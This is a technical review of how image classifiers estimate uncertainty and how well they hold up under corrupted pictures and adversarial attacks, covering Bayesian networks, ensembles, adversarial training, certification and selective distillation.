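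This kind of sampling takes so much computation that the further tests used small networks. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian networks again beat an ensemble of ten on clean pictures, but at corruption intensity 4 they did worse than even a single ordinary network on all four types of noise. On MNIST-C, the Bayesian networks were most competitive on digits that had been rotated, sheared, rescaled or moved. With fog or changed brightness, a Bayesian convolutional network with a Laplace prior did no better than random guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. The failure on brightness is especially striking because brightness is one of the easiest corruptions for an ordinary network.

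The pattern fits the theory that a Bayesian network keeps random values for weights that don't affect its output on clean data. Izmailov and colleagues tried a "cold" posterior, which concentrates on the best-fitting weights. It helped with some types of noise, hurt with brightness changes and stripes on digits, and made little difference on average. Priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian did not solve the problem either.

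Ensembles and dropout largely avoid the problem because they stay close to ordinary regularised training. They may do well on corrupted images partly because they represent less epistemic uncertainty than the exact posterior would, so their good results are weak evidence that representing this uncertainty makes predictions robust.

One limitation is that none of these networks were trained on randomly altered copies of the pictures, a standard technique called data augmentation, because it is hard to combine with exact Bayesian sampling. A network trained on altered copies would presumably use some of the idle weights, so the gap might be smaller for networks trained in the usual way.

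### A prior fitted to the training pictures

Izmailov and colleagues' own repair, called EmpCov, changes the prior on the first layer. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the weights leading to each unit get the prior

$$w\sim\mathcal N(0,\ \alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Along a direction in which the training inputs have variance $\sigma_i^2$, the weights have a prior variance of $\alpha\sigma_i^2+\epsilon$. Directions that the data never use therefore get almost no random weight.

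In the earlier example of grey photographs stored in colour, a pixel's red and green values are always equal. If each has variance 1, the variance is 2 along the direction in which both rise together and 0 along the direction in which they differ. With $\alpha=1$ and $\epsilon=0.0001$, the prior standard deviation of the weights is about 1.41 along the first direction and 0.01 along the second. A reddish tint moves the input along the second direction, so it has almost no effect on the network's output.

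The new prior improved accuracy on most corruptions, particularly noise, for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and made both competitive with deep ensembles. On images with altered contrast, however, the Bayesian network for CIFAR-10 was still less accurate than a single ordinary network.

For a convolutional network on MNIST, the prior alone did not help much. Some corruptions raise an image's average brightness. If every pixel in a patch becomes brighter by $c$, a filter's output changes by $c\sum_i w_i$, which can be large when the weights $w_i$ are random. Izmailov and colleagues added a prior that constrains the sum of the weights, and accuracy improved substantially.

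### Matching corrupted features to clean ones

The EmpCov prior acts only on the first layer and requires new posterior samples. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-trained Bayesian Neural Networks*, avoid both limitations with a method called ShiftMatch, which leaves the weights alone and corrects the features at every layer. It needs a batch of test pictures with similar corruption. Let $\tilde H$ be the features of that batch after subtracting their mean, $C_{\text{test}}$ their covariance, and $C_{\text{train}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ the covariance and mean of the training features. The corrected features are

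$$H'=\tilde H\,C_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\,C_{\text{train}}^{1/2}+M_{\text{train}}$$

With a single feature, this is ordinary rescaling. Suppose the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, but a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in a batch of foggy pictures. A value of 8.5 in that batch is one standard deviation above the foggy mean, so its corrected value is 7, one standard deviation above the training mean.

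The full version also corrects the relations between neighbouring positions in the picture, so it can undo blur. Gaussian blur weakens each level of detail by a fixed factor. If it halves the strength of fine detail everywhere, this shows up in the batch's covariances, and the correction doubles the strength again. Wang and Aitchison prove that with unlimited pictures the correction removes such a blur perfectly. The proof requires dividing by the blur's factors, so it does not cover a blur that erases some detail completely.

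They applied ShiftMatch to existing posterior samples for CIFAR-10, each of which had taken an hour to compute on 512 of Google's AI chips. The table shows the gain in accuracy at the highest corruption intensity in CIFAR-10-C, both for ShiftMatch and for a simpler correction that adjusts only means and variances, as batch normalisation does when engineers leave it on at test time.

| Networks | Means and variances only | ShiftMatch |
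|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior samples | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 10.6% | 12.4% |

Without correction, the Bayesian average was worse than the ensemble at every level of corruption. With ShiftMatch, the two performed about equally well, so the more exact posterior still had no clear advantage over an ensemble. Most of the gain came from the simpler correction, which does not involve epistemic uncertainty.

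ShiftMatch also helped a single ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, where it beat test-time batch normalisation, especially at high corruption intensities. The test batches had 1,000 images, and 10,000 training images were enough to estimate the clean statistics. On MNIST-C, ShiftMatch was better overall than the EmpCov prior and an ensemble of 50, but it did poorly when digits were moved within the frame, which is not the kind of uniform change it can reverse.

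The method's main practical limit is that it needs a batch of images. It suits a camera with a dirty lens, but not a website that receives one blurred photograph among many sharp ones. The comparison in the table also somewhat favors the corrected networks, because the uncorrected ones process each picture separately.

### Small additions to a large network

In much of the later work, researchers try to get the benefits of an ensemble from one large network. Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) tested epinets on ImageNet-C in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*. These epinets received both the image and the large network's features, so they could in principle respond to a corruption that the features miss. The researchers averaged predictions over 1,000 random values of the epistemic index.

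Adding an epinet to the ResNet left the corruption error about the same, improved calibration slightly and did not improve the negative log-likelihood. Only joint predictions, which cover several labels at once, improved greatly. Better joint predictions could help an engineer decide which foggy pictures are worth labelling, but they do little to help someone classify a single picture correctly. Lu and colleagues describe epinets as "far from the complete solution".

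Their ensembles of up to 30 ResNets also became worse calibrated as they grew, unlike those in the 2019 tests. A possible explanation is that averaging in more members lowers confidence and usually raises accuracy, so an ensemble whose members are not overconfident becomes underconfident. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which sharpening the averaged predictions removed the problem. Whether an ensemble improves calibration under corruption therefore depends on how overconfident its members are, and so on their training.

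Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Ensemble*, built ensembles from a pretrained vision transformer, a type of network that has replaced ResNets in many systems. All members share the pretrained weights $W_0$, which stay fixed. Member $i$ adds its own small correction to the weight matrices in the attention layers:

$$W_i=W_0+B_iA_i$$

The matrices $B_i$ and $A_i$ are long and thin, so they contain few numbers. On CIFAR-100, each ensemble member had about 667,000 trainable weights, compared with 87 million in the whole network. An ensemble of 16 needed 12% more weights than a single network.

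On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which include 19 types of corruption at five severities, this ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated than the alternatives, including 16 fully trained copies of the network.

| Network | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, all weights trained | 76.6% | 0.145 |
| Single network, small correction only | 79.6% | 0.014 |
| 16 networks, all weights trained | 79.8% | 0.100 |
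| 16 networks, small corrections only | 82.5% | 0.035 |

Restricting what one network could learn improved its accuracy about as much as training 16 full copies, and improved its calibration far more. Combining 16 restricted networks raised accuracy further but made calibration slightly worse, because they were underconfident. The method's good calibration therefore seems to come mostly from preserving the pretrained weights, and little from disagreement between the networks. If the same is true under corruption, the results on CIFAR-100-C reflect the effects of fine-tuning more than those of epistemic uncertainty.

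### Random activation functions under heavy noise

*Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner, October 2026) gets varied predictions from one network without dropping any features. During both training and testing, each unit randomly uses one of two activation functions, ReLU or a smoother variant called SiLU. Training takes about as long as for an ordinary network, but testing takes about five times as long because the method averages five passes through the network.

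Their corruption test covers only Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. The last row of the table is a calculated baseline for a classifier that ignores the picture and gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1.

| Method | Accuracy, severity 1 | Accuracy, severity 3 | Accuracy, severity 5 | Calibration error, severity 5 | Negative log-likelihood, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 83.0% | 43.9% | 17.2% | 0.263 | 3.55 |
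| Ensemble of five | 85.0% | 43.0% | 15.9% | 0.266 | 4.01 |
| Random activations | 84.0% | 43.1% | 17.0% | 0.162 | 2.98 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 28.3% | 12.4% | 11.4% | 0.288 | 3.86 |
| Ignoring the picture | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 2.30 |

Random activations had the best calibration error and negative log-likelihood at the highest severity. But every method had a worse negative log-likelihood and Brier score at that severity than the classifier that ignores the picture. The networks extracted a little information from the noisy pictures, but their overconfidence worsened these scores more than the information improved them.

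The top three methods differ little in accuracy, and most of the results come from a single training run. The Laplace figures, about 28% at severity 1, also look odd. That method starts from an ordinary trained network, and an ensemble of five such networks was right 85% of the time at the same severity, which is very unlikely if each network is right only about 28% of the time. Averaging over altered copies of each test picture, which also uses an ordinary network, scored only 29%. Something may have gone wrong with both baselines, but the comparison does not include a plain single network that could show whether it did.

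### Merging predictions by their uncertainty

The methods above count every prediction equally. Yeo, Kar and Zamir, in *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, instead give more weight to predictions that appear reliable for the given picture. One of their networks works from the original picture, and seven others work from processed versions, such as edge maps and greyscale, sharpened or smoothed copies. They hope that a given corruption will spoil only some of the versions. For example, smoothing removes much of the noise, and an edge map changes little when the lighting changes.

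The networks predict properties of each pixel, such as its distance from the camera. Each also outputs an estimate of its own error, which serves as a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The merged prediction weights each network's prediction $\hat z_j$ by the inverse of its variance:

$$\hat z=\frac{\sum_j \hat z_j/\sigma_j^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

Suppose that a wall is 10 metres away in a noisy photograph. The network that uses the smoothed version estimates 10 metres with a standard deviation of 1. The network that uses the original estimates 16 metres with a standard deviation of 3. Their weights are 1 and 1/9, so the merged estimate is

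$$\frac{10+16/9}{1+1/9}=10.6$$

A plain average would give 13. The table shows what happens if the second network makes the same mistake but reports less uncertainty. The last column assumes the networks' errors are independent.

| Reported standard deviation of the wrong estimate | Its share of the weight | Merged estimate | Merged standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 10.6 | 0.95 |
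| 1 | 50% | 13.0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 14.8 | 0.45 |

In the bottom row, the merged estimate is worse than a plain average, yet its reported uncertainty is lower than that of either network alone. The true distance is more than ten reported standard deviations from the merged estimate. With two networks, weighting beats plain averaging only if the network whose estimate was thrown off by the noise also has the larger uncertainty.

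Yeo and colleagues found that this condition often fails without special training. As they added noise, predictions got clearly worse, but neither the reported uncertainty nor the disagreement within a deep ensemble rose to match. They therefore trained the networks further on images with Gaussian noise and blur, keeping the predictions nearly constant while adjusting the reported uncertainty towards the actual error. The uncertainty then tracked errors much better on 11 other distortions.

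With this extra training, weighted merging was much better than weighting the eight networks equally, and it also beat an ordinary ensemble of the same size. However, the useful uncertainty came from examples of corruption, not from a measure of missing knowledge. The processed versions helped separately from the extra training, since merging them still beat an ordinary ensemble given the same training.

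For classification, the processed versions helped without weighting by uncertainty. Yeo and colleagues averaged the probabilities from eight ResNet-50s and tested the ensemble on ImageNet-C.

| Method | Error on clean pictures | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 24.37% | 76.21% |
| Ordinary ensemble of eight | 21.50% | 70.43% |
| Eight processed versions | 21.61% | 67.85% |

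The two ensembles have almost the same error on clean pictures, so the 2.6-point difference under corruption reflects robustness rather than general accuracy. Compared with the single network, the ordinary ensemble reduced the corruption error by about 8% and the clean error by about 12%, so much of its gain may come from being a better classifier in general.

### Comparisons with data augmentation and larger networks

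Training on altered images can also make a network more robust, without estimating uncertainty. In the tests on individual pixels, Yeo and colleagues compared their method with single networks trained on images altered by an adversary or repainted in different styles. These networks did better than the ordinary ensemble, but merging by uncertainty did notably better than either. Yeo and colleagues also cite earlier research in which training on Gaussian noise made networks more robust to other noise but less robust to fog and contrast changes.

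The evidence on larger networks is mixed. The wider networks from 2019 did not help under medium and heavy corruption. But Lu and colleagues found that deeper ResNets, with up to 200 layers instead of 50, lowered the corruption error more than ensembles of up to 30 ResNet-50s did. The deeper networks also improved negative log-likelihood more. For a fixed amount of computation, one deeper network might therefore work better than an ensemble, at least on ImageNet-C.

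### Rejecting the most uncertain pictures

A network that cannot classify a corrupted picture correctly can still decline to answer. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by keeping only predictions above a confidence threshold. On pictures with Gaussian blur at intensity 3, the remaining predictions were more accurate with ensembles and dropout than with other methods.

The most accurate method may not be the best one for this purpose. Variational inference was the least accurate method on clean handwritten digits and about as accurate as the others on rotated and shifted ones, but it made the fewest confident mistakes under heavy shift. A user who can pass difficult digits to a person might therefore prefer it.

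Postels and colleagues measured how well uncertainty ranks pictures for rejection, using a score that adjusts for the network's overall accuracy. They sorted the pictures from most to least certain and computed the network's accuracy on the most certain picture, then on the two most certain, and so on. The score is 0 for a random order and 100 if every correct answer comes before every wrong one. If the answers for four sorted pictures are right, wrong, right and wrong, the score is about 57.

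Researchers compared single-pass methods against dropout on CIFAR-10 pictures with increasing Gaussian noise, and in a driving simulator. In the simulator, networks trained on midday scenes had to label every pixel as the sun went down. One of the single-pass methods, MIR, trains the network to reconstruct the picture from its features to avoid discarding information.

| Method | CIFAR-10 with noise | Driving as daylight fades |
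|---|---|---|
| Single network's entropy | 43.4 | 25.9 |
| Dropout | 65.5 | 91.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 60.6 | not tested |
| SNGP (feature distance) | 64.6 | 66.7 |
| MIR (feature density) | 55.0 | 72.5 |
| DDU (feature density) | 34.3 | not tested |

On noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, SNGP was about as good as dropout. In the simulator, both single-pass methods did much better than the single network's entropy but much worse than dropout, although all four networks labelled midday scenes about equally well. However, dropout's extra passes take time, which matters in a car that has to react quickly.

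At the highest level of Gaussian noise in the 2026 tests, the best network was right about 17% of the time. Even with a ranking that perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, it would have to reject about five pictures in six to avoid errors.

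## Tests with inputs altered by an adversary

Random noise at some pixels raises a network's score and at others lowers it, so most of the effect cancels, but an adversary can choose a change whose effects add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, with weights of equal size. The worst change then moves the score about $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$ times as far as random noise of the same size. The adversary can also try to keep the network's uncertainty low, whereas accidental damage would leave it low only by chance.

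In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) compared random noise with deliberate attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with dropout. They applied selective prediction, which rejects the most uncertain inputs, to an equal mix of clean and altered pictures and averaged the accuracy over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. The average was 99.4% with random noise, the same as for clean pictures alone. With a deliberate attack of the same size it was 22.9%, and 19.7% if the attack also aimed to lower the uncertainty. Rejecting pictures at random would have given about 50%, so the network was mostly more uncertain about clean pictures than about attacked ones.

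### The idealised model without adversarial examples

Gal and Smith (2018) once gave a theoretical reason to expect better. In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, they prove that a certain kind of Bayesian neural network has no adversarial examples. With two classes, a prediction is confident if it gives one class a probability above 0.9. An adversarial example is either a small change to an input that turns a confident prediction of one class into a confident prediction of the other, or an input far from the training data that gets a confident prediction.

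The idealised network gives every training picture a probability of 1 for its correct class. Its output changes continuously, so around each training picture there is a small ball in which the prediction stays confident and the class stays the same. Outside all the balls, the theorem requires the epistemic uncertainty $I$ to exceed the entropy of a 0.9 to 0.1 prediction:

$$I > H(0.1)\approx 0.47\ \text{bits}$$

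Total entropy is never smaller than $I$, so outside the balls both classes have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and the network gives no confident answer. A picture inside a ball gets the class of the training picture at its centre.

A network that recognised only near-copies of its training pictures would also pass this test but be useless. Gal and Smith therefore also require a network to have the right invariances. Their example is a dataset of two concentric spheres, one per class. Earlier research had found adversarial examples on the spheres themselves, even for a network trained on 50 million points. A network with rotation invariance built in needs only one training point from each sphere to classify all the other points on them correctly.

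| Condition | Real networks |
|---|---|
| Every training picture gets probability 1 for its label | Large networks often come close |
| No training picture has conflicting labels | Often fails, but Gal and Smith say the proof can do without it |
| The network ignores every change that leaves the label the same | Fails in part: convolution helps with shifts, but nobody can list all such changes for photographs |
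| The training data represent every kind of valid input | Fails, for instance if all the training pictures are sharp |
| Epistemic uncertainty is high everywhere outside the balls | Fails |

Missing invariances or missing kinds of input make the network reject good pictures, which is a nuisance but not a security problem. The last condition prevents confident mistakes, and it nearly assumes the conclusion. Gal and Smith stress that they do not prove that a network meeting the conditions exists. D'Angelo and Henning found that the uncertainty of common ReLU networks does not reliably grow with distance from the data. Gal and Smith also found "holes" in the uncertainty from dropout, regions far from the training digits where it fell to zero although near-exact sampling still showed some uncertainty. Combining several dropout networks filled some of the holes.

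The theory's proposers tested it on artificial digits using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. An attack changed 14% of the Bayesian network's labels, not much more than the 10% changed by random noise of the same size. For an ordinary network, the attack changed 52% and the noise 3%. These results looked encouraging, although the Bayesian network handled noise worse than the ordinary one did, as the theory of unused weights would predict.

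### Bayesian networks under stronger attacks

Other early experiments supported the same conclusion. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (2017) found that uncertainty rose as attacks grew stronger, and argued that this could be used to build detectors. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) cites several studies in which Bayesian networks resisted attacks better than ordinary networks did.

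Feng and colleagues checked the public code behind four such claims and found errors that had weakened the attacks or distorted the comparison. One Bayesian network had a published accuracy of 97% on attacked digits, which fell to 2.2% when the errors were fixed. They also reran Smith and Gal's experiment on detecting attacked photographs of cats and dogs. Detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. They do not dispute the theory in the 2022 paper, which concerns the limit of infinite data.

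They then trained their own networks.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digits: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% | 0.6% |
| Digits: ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10: dropout | 94.1% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10: variational inference | 94.8% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10: ordinary network | 93.5% | 4.7% |

The network's uncertainty did slightly better than its answers in one case. On the mixture of clean and attacked digits, the near-exact posterior scored 60%, where chance is 50% and a perfect detector would score 87.5%. Its score fell to 41% on pictures of clothing, so these results give little support for using uncertainty to detect attacks.

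Attackers can also disguise unknown classes. A dropout network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 77.5% on a mixture of familiar pictures and pictures of house numbers. After an attack lowered the network's uncertainty about the house numbers, its score fell to 15.3% because it rejected mostly familiar pictures.

In general, an adversary who knows the network can make this kind of detector worse than useless. Feng and colleagues cite a theoretical reason to doubt claims of a highly reliable detector. Anyone who had one could in principle turn it into a robust classifier, though only with an impractical amount of computation. Robust classification remains unsolved after about a decade of work, so reliable detection is probably not easy either.

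### Certified robustness

A network that resists every known attack may still fail against an unknown one. A certificate is a proof that no change to the input within a given size alters the predicted class, so it covers unknown attacks within that size too. In *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained the first Bayesian networks with useful certificates. They point out that nobody can check in practice whether the idealised assumptions hold.

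Wicker and colleagues follow ranges of values through the network. Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −3 and inputs 0.5 and 0.2, so its sum is 0.4. If each input may change by up to 0.1, the sum may change by up to $(2+3)\times 0.1=0.5$, so it lies between −0.1 and 0.9. Repeating this for every layer gives a lower limit on the probability of the correct class and upper limits on the others. For a Bayesian network, these limits are averaged over the sampled networks. If the lower limit for the correct class is still above the upper limits for the others, no input change of the allowed size can alter the prediction.

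They also put the limit into training. The usual likelihood of a label is the probability $p_y(x)$ that the network gives it, and they replaced this with

$$0.25\,p_y(x)+0.75\,\underline{p}_y(x)$$

where $\underline{p}_y(x)$ is the lower limit over all permitted changes. With it, they certified up to 75% of handwritten digits and 73% of clothing pictures against changes of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, they certified up to 50% of pictures against changes of 1/255, an eighth of the size that Feng and colleagues allowed.

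Neither standard training nor training on attacked examples produced any certificates on digits, although the networks trained on attacked examples resisted the attack on about 80% of digits. A digit without a certificate may still be safe from attack, because the ranges include values that cannot occur.

The protection seems to come from the worst-case training. Wicker and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 result as comparable to the best for non-Bayesian networks. The certificate covers only the predicted class, so an attacker could still change the uncertainty score and cause false alarms. Uncertainty on unaltered images from unknown classes did improve. Most of the CIFAR-10 networks had been more confident about house numbers than about familiar pictures, and the new training reversed this.

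### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked pictures with their correct labels, is the standard practical defence. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, asked whether it also protects the uncertainty score. They give a reason why it might. For two classes, let $z$ be the true probability of a class and $\beta$ the amount by which an attacker can shift the network's output. The best output for the network is then

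$$\alpha=z-\beta(2z-1)$$

With $z=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, this is 0.82, and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.68 bits. The network becomes underconfident, so an attacker has to raise its confidence by more to make it overconfident.

They tested 23 adversarially trained networks, 15 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet. Most were indeed underconfident, and after attacks that raised their confidence, only 5 of the CIFAR-10 networks and 4 of the ImageNet ones were overconfident on average. A further test used the entropy of six CIFAR-10 networks' predictions to separate familiar pictures from pictures of similar unknown classes. Before the attack, the AUROCs were between 0.82 and 0.84. The attack lowered five of them to between 0.64 and 0.68, and the sixth to 0.35. Adversarial training does help, since in earlier work even small changes to unknown inputs could make undefended networks more certain about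 them than about any familiar input.

A network's accuracy under attack poorly predicted how well its uncertainty score resisted attack. The network that fell to 0.35 kept 64% accuracy under ordinary attacks, while another with only 52% accuracy had one of the most stable entropies. All of these are single networks, so the study provides no direct evidence about epistemic uncertainty.

Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, measured mutual information using five CIFAR-10 networks with dropout. The table shows how well it detected pictures of house numbers when at most 1% of familiar pictures could be wrongly flagged. The score is an AUROC rescaled so that 0.5 represents chance.

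| Training | Unaltered house numbers | Altered to lower the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| On attacks against the class | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| On attacks against the uncertainty | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Training against attacks on the uncertainty protected the epistemic score, while training against wrong answers did not protect it at all. The 0.84 from the uncertainty training is odd, though, because the alteration was meant to hide the house numbers and instead made them easier to detect. Everett and colleagues used a simple attack, which evidently failed against this ensemble. A stronger one might succeed, but they left that test for later. In a harder test with ImageNet photographs, their method scored only 0.53 under attack.

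### Testing a batch of pictures

As with accidental corruption, detection is easier when many pictures are affected. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming pictures with a pool of clean ones. The test checks whether the network's features are unusually spread out or bunched together, and whether they react unusually to a little added noise. To set the threshold, it repeatedly shuffles the two groups together and measures how large a difference arises by chance, which controls the false-alarm rate.

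The test detected the attack almost every time in batches of ten attacked pictures with changes of up to 4/255. It also beat earlier tests when only a fifth of the batch was adversarial, and Zhou and colleagues report that it still worked against an attack designed to evade it. This is the most promising result for detection here, though the test measures "uncertainty" as a property of features rather than as disagreement between models. Like monitoring a camera's average entropy, the test can raise false alarms after harmless changes and does not identify which pictures were attacked.

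### Clean, attacked and corrupted pictures in one benchmark

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared seven kinds of adversarial training on all three kinds of picture. The paper's own method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), applies to evidential networks with outputs $\alpha_k$. It rewards correct evidence on clean pictures and penalises differences in $\log\alpha$ between a clean picture and its attacked version. This encourages the outputs to stay stable under attack but does not guarantee it. If no $\log\alpha_k$ moves by more than 0.1, the total evidence changes by at most about 11% and no class probability rises by more than about 22%.

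The rejection score in the table is the percentage of all pictures that the network both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all rejection rates, so lower is better. The networks are large and were trained on CIFAR-10 with basic data augmentation. IKL-AT and TRADES-EMFF are recent forms of adversarial training.

| Training | Accuracy: clean | Attacked | Corrupted | Rejection score: clean | Attacked | Corrupted |
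|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 76.1% | 2.8 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 76.7% | 3.5 | 11.3 | 6.4 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0% | 50.4% | 76.0% | 3.7 | 14.0 | 6.8 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 79.9% | 2.2 | 10.7 | 4.6 |

EV-AT has the best rejection scores throughout, but these depend on accuracy as well as on uncertainty. If $e$ is the error rate and $A$ is the AUROC for separating mistakes from correct answers, the score as a fraction is

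$$\frac{e^2}{2}+e(1-e)(1-A)$$

Solving for $A$ gives about 0.86 on clean pictures and 0.97 on attacked ones for both EV-AT and plain adversarial training, so EV-AT's advantage comes from making fewer mistakes, not from ranking them better. For IKL-AT, $A$ is only 0.81 on clean pictures and 0.93 on attacked ones. This supports the main finding of Sournac and colleagues, that training can make a network harder to fool while making its uncertainty less informative.

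They also conclude that uncertainty stops separating right answers from wrong ones under attack, which seems too strong given these values of $A$. Most of the rise in the rejection score comes from the extra mistakes, but the network is very confident in some of them. With a different augmentation, one of the stronger existing methods could accept only 26% of attacked pictures while keeping at most 5% of the accepted answers wrong, whereas a perfect ranking would have allowed about 55%. The main comparison uses attacks aimed at the predicted class, and an attack that also lowered the uncertainty would probably do more damage.

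### Whether protection carries over

Protection against attacks is only loosely related to protection against common corruptions. IKL-AT is 4.5 points more accurate than plain adversarial training on attacked pictures but only 0.6 points more accurate on corrupted ones, where its rejection score is worse. With a stronger augmentation called AutoAugment, TRADES-EMFF is 3.2 points more accurate than IKL-AT on corrupted pictures but 4.7 points less accurate on attacked ones. EV-AT improves on plain adversarial training for both attacked and corrupted pictures, so the two goals are compatible. The table doesn't include an ordinary network, so it can't show how much adversarial training itself helps with corruption.

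The Bayesian networks' tolerance of random noise did not protect them against attacks of the same size. Mu and Gilmer's retraining experiment suggested that protection against one accidental corruption may not carry over to another, and *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports the same for ImageNet networks trained further on either blur or noise.

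## Building a surrogate model from a network's reliable predictions

Engineers cannot easily remove something false that a network learned from corrupted inputs, because the same weights also store what it learned correctly. They can instead train a second network, the surrogate, on only the original's outputs that seem reliable. For example, the original might label blurred photos of cats as dogs, but with high epistemic uncertainty. A surrogate trained only on outputs with low epistemic uncertainty should learn to recognize cats in sharp photos without learning this mistake.

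This idea has no standard formulation, and its parts come from separate lines of research. The word "surrogate" also has other uses. In engineering, it usually means a fast emulator of a slow simulation. *Robust DNN Surrogate Models with Uncertainty Quantification via Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Li, 2022) trains networks to predict how a clamped plate bends, which avoids solving the equations for every new plate. An emulator should copy the simulation everywhere, while the surrogate discussed here should leave out part of the original. *Uncertainty Surrogates for Deep Learning* (Achanta and Tagasovska, 2021) uses the word for a layer of features inside a single classifier. It trains this layer to resemble a fixed pattern for each class, such as a small image of the class name, and uses the distance between the features and the predicted class's pattern as an uncertainty score.

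### The procedure

Distillation means training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. To build a surrogate, engineers add a filter and a way to abstain:

1. Run the teacher on a pool of inputs $x_i$ and record its probabilities $p_T(x_i)$.
2. Compute an epistemic score $u(x_i)$ for each input, for example the disagreement within an ensemble.
3. Turn each score into a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. A strict filter sets $w_i=0$ above some threshold, and a softer one might use $w_i=1-u(x_i)/u_{\max}$.
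4. Train the student, with outputs $p_S(x_i)$, to minimise the weighted loss below.
5. Have the student decline to answer where it had no reliable teaching.

$$L=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x_i)\,\|\,p_S(x_i)\big)}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero if the student's probabilities equal the teacher's and grows as they move apart.

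Suppose that the pool contains 100 pictures of cats. The teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 on the 90 sharp ones and 0.05 on the 10 blurred ones. If the student gives the same output for all 100, the loss is smallest when that output is the weighted average of the teacher's probabilities. With equal weights, this is

$$\frac{90\times 0.95+10\times 0.05}{100}=0.86$$

If the blurred pictures have a weight of 0.1, it rises to

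$$\frac{90\times 0.95+0.1\times 10\times 0.05}{90+0.1\times 10}=0.94$$

But if the teacher is also confident about the blurred pictures, which can easily happen, all the weights stay at 1 and the average stays at 0.86. With only the classes "cat" and "dog", a teacher that gives "dog" 0.95 has the same entropy as one that gives "cat" 0.95, so weighting by entropy would give mistakes and correct answers the same weight. Mutual information could still separate them, but it can be at most 0.29 bits here.

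### What a filter can remove

The example assumes that the student cannot distinguish sharp pictures from blurred ones. A more capable student can fit the two groups separately. Its loss on the blurred pictures is then smallest when it outputs the teacher's 0.05, whether those pictures have a weight of 1 or 0.1, so with enough training it copies the mistake in full. Only a weight of zero removes the false target, and the student's output for a blurred cat then depends on how it generalises from sharp pictures.

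Dropping the corrupted inputs may not be enough either, as a result about linear regression suggests. Cui and Pei (2026) prove in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* that a linear student trained on a random resample of a linear teacher's outputs ends up with exactly the teacher's weights. By the same reasoning, a linear student trained on a filtered pool also ends up with those weights, provided that the remaining inputs still determine every weight.

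For example, suppose that the teacher computes

$$y=2x_1+5x_2$$

where the 2 is correct and the 5 is a false lesson from corrupted inputs. If $x_2$ varies even slightly, independently of $x_1$, among the reliable inputs, the student recovers the 5 exactly. If $x_2$ is zero in all of them, ordinary regularised training shrinks its weight to zero, as with the dead pixels that Izmailov and colleagues analysed. In this linear case, the filter removes only what the reliable inputs never use.

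Neural networks do not copy each other as exactly as linear models can, but the linear case suggests that a student is more likely to reproduce its teacher's mistakes when it has the same architecture and trains on a large, varied pool of inputs.

### Weighting the teacher by its confidence

Most research on selective distillation aims to make small networks more accurate, not to remove the effects of corruption. It also tends to use simpler signals than epistemic uncertainty. Gore, Dey and Mishra (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Dual-Student Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Image Classification*, weight each picture by the teacher's entropy $H$, relative to its maximum for $C$ classes:

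$$w(x)=1-\frac{H(p_T(x))}{\log C}$$

The teacher was a ResNet-50, and the students were two smaller networks trained side by side on 100 classes of ImageNet. The table shows accuracy as each part of the method was added.

| Training signal | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 78.2% | 76.1% |
| Teacher added | 81.9% | 80.5% |
| Entropy weights added | 82.8% | 81.0% |
| Students also learn from each other | 83.8% | 81.5% |

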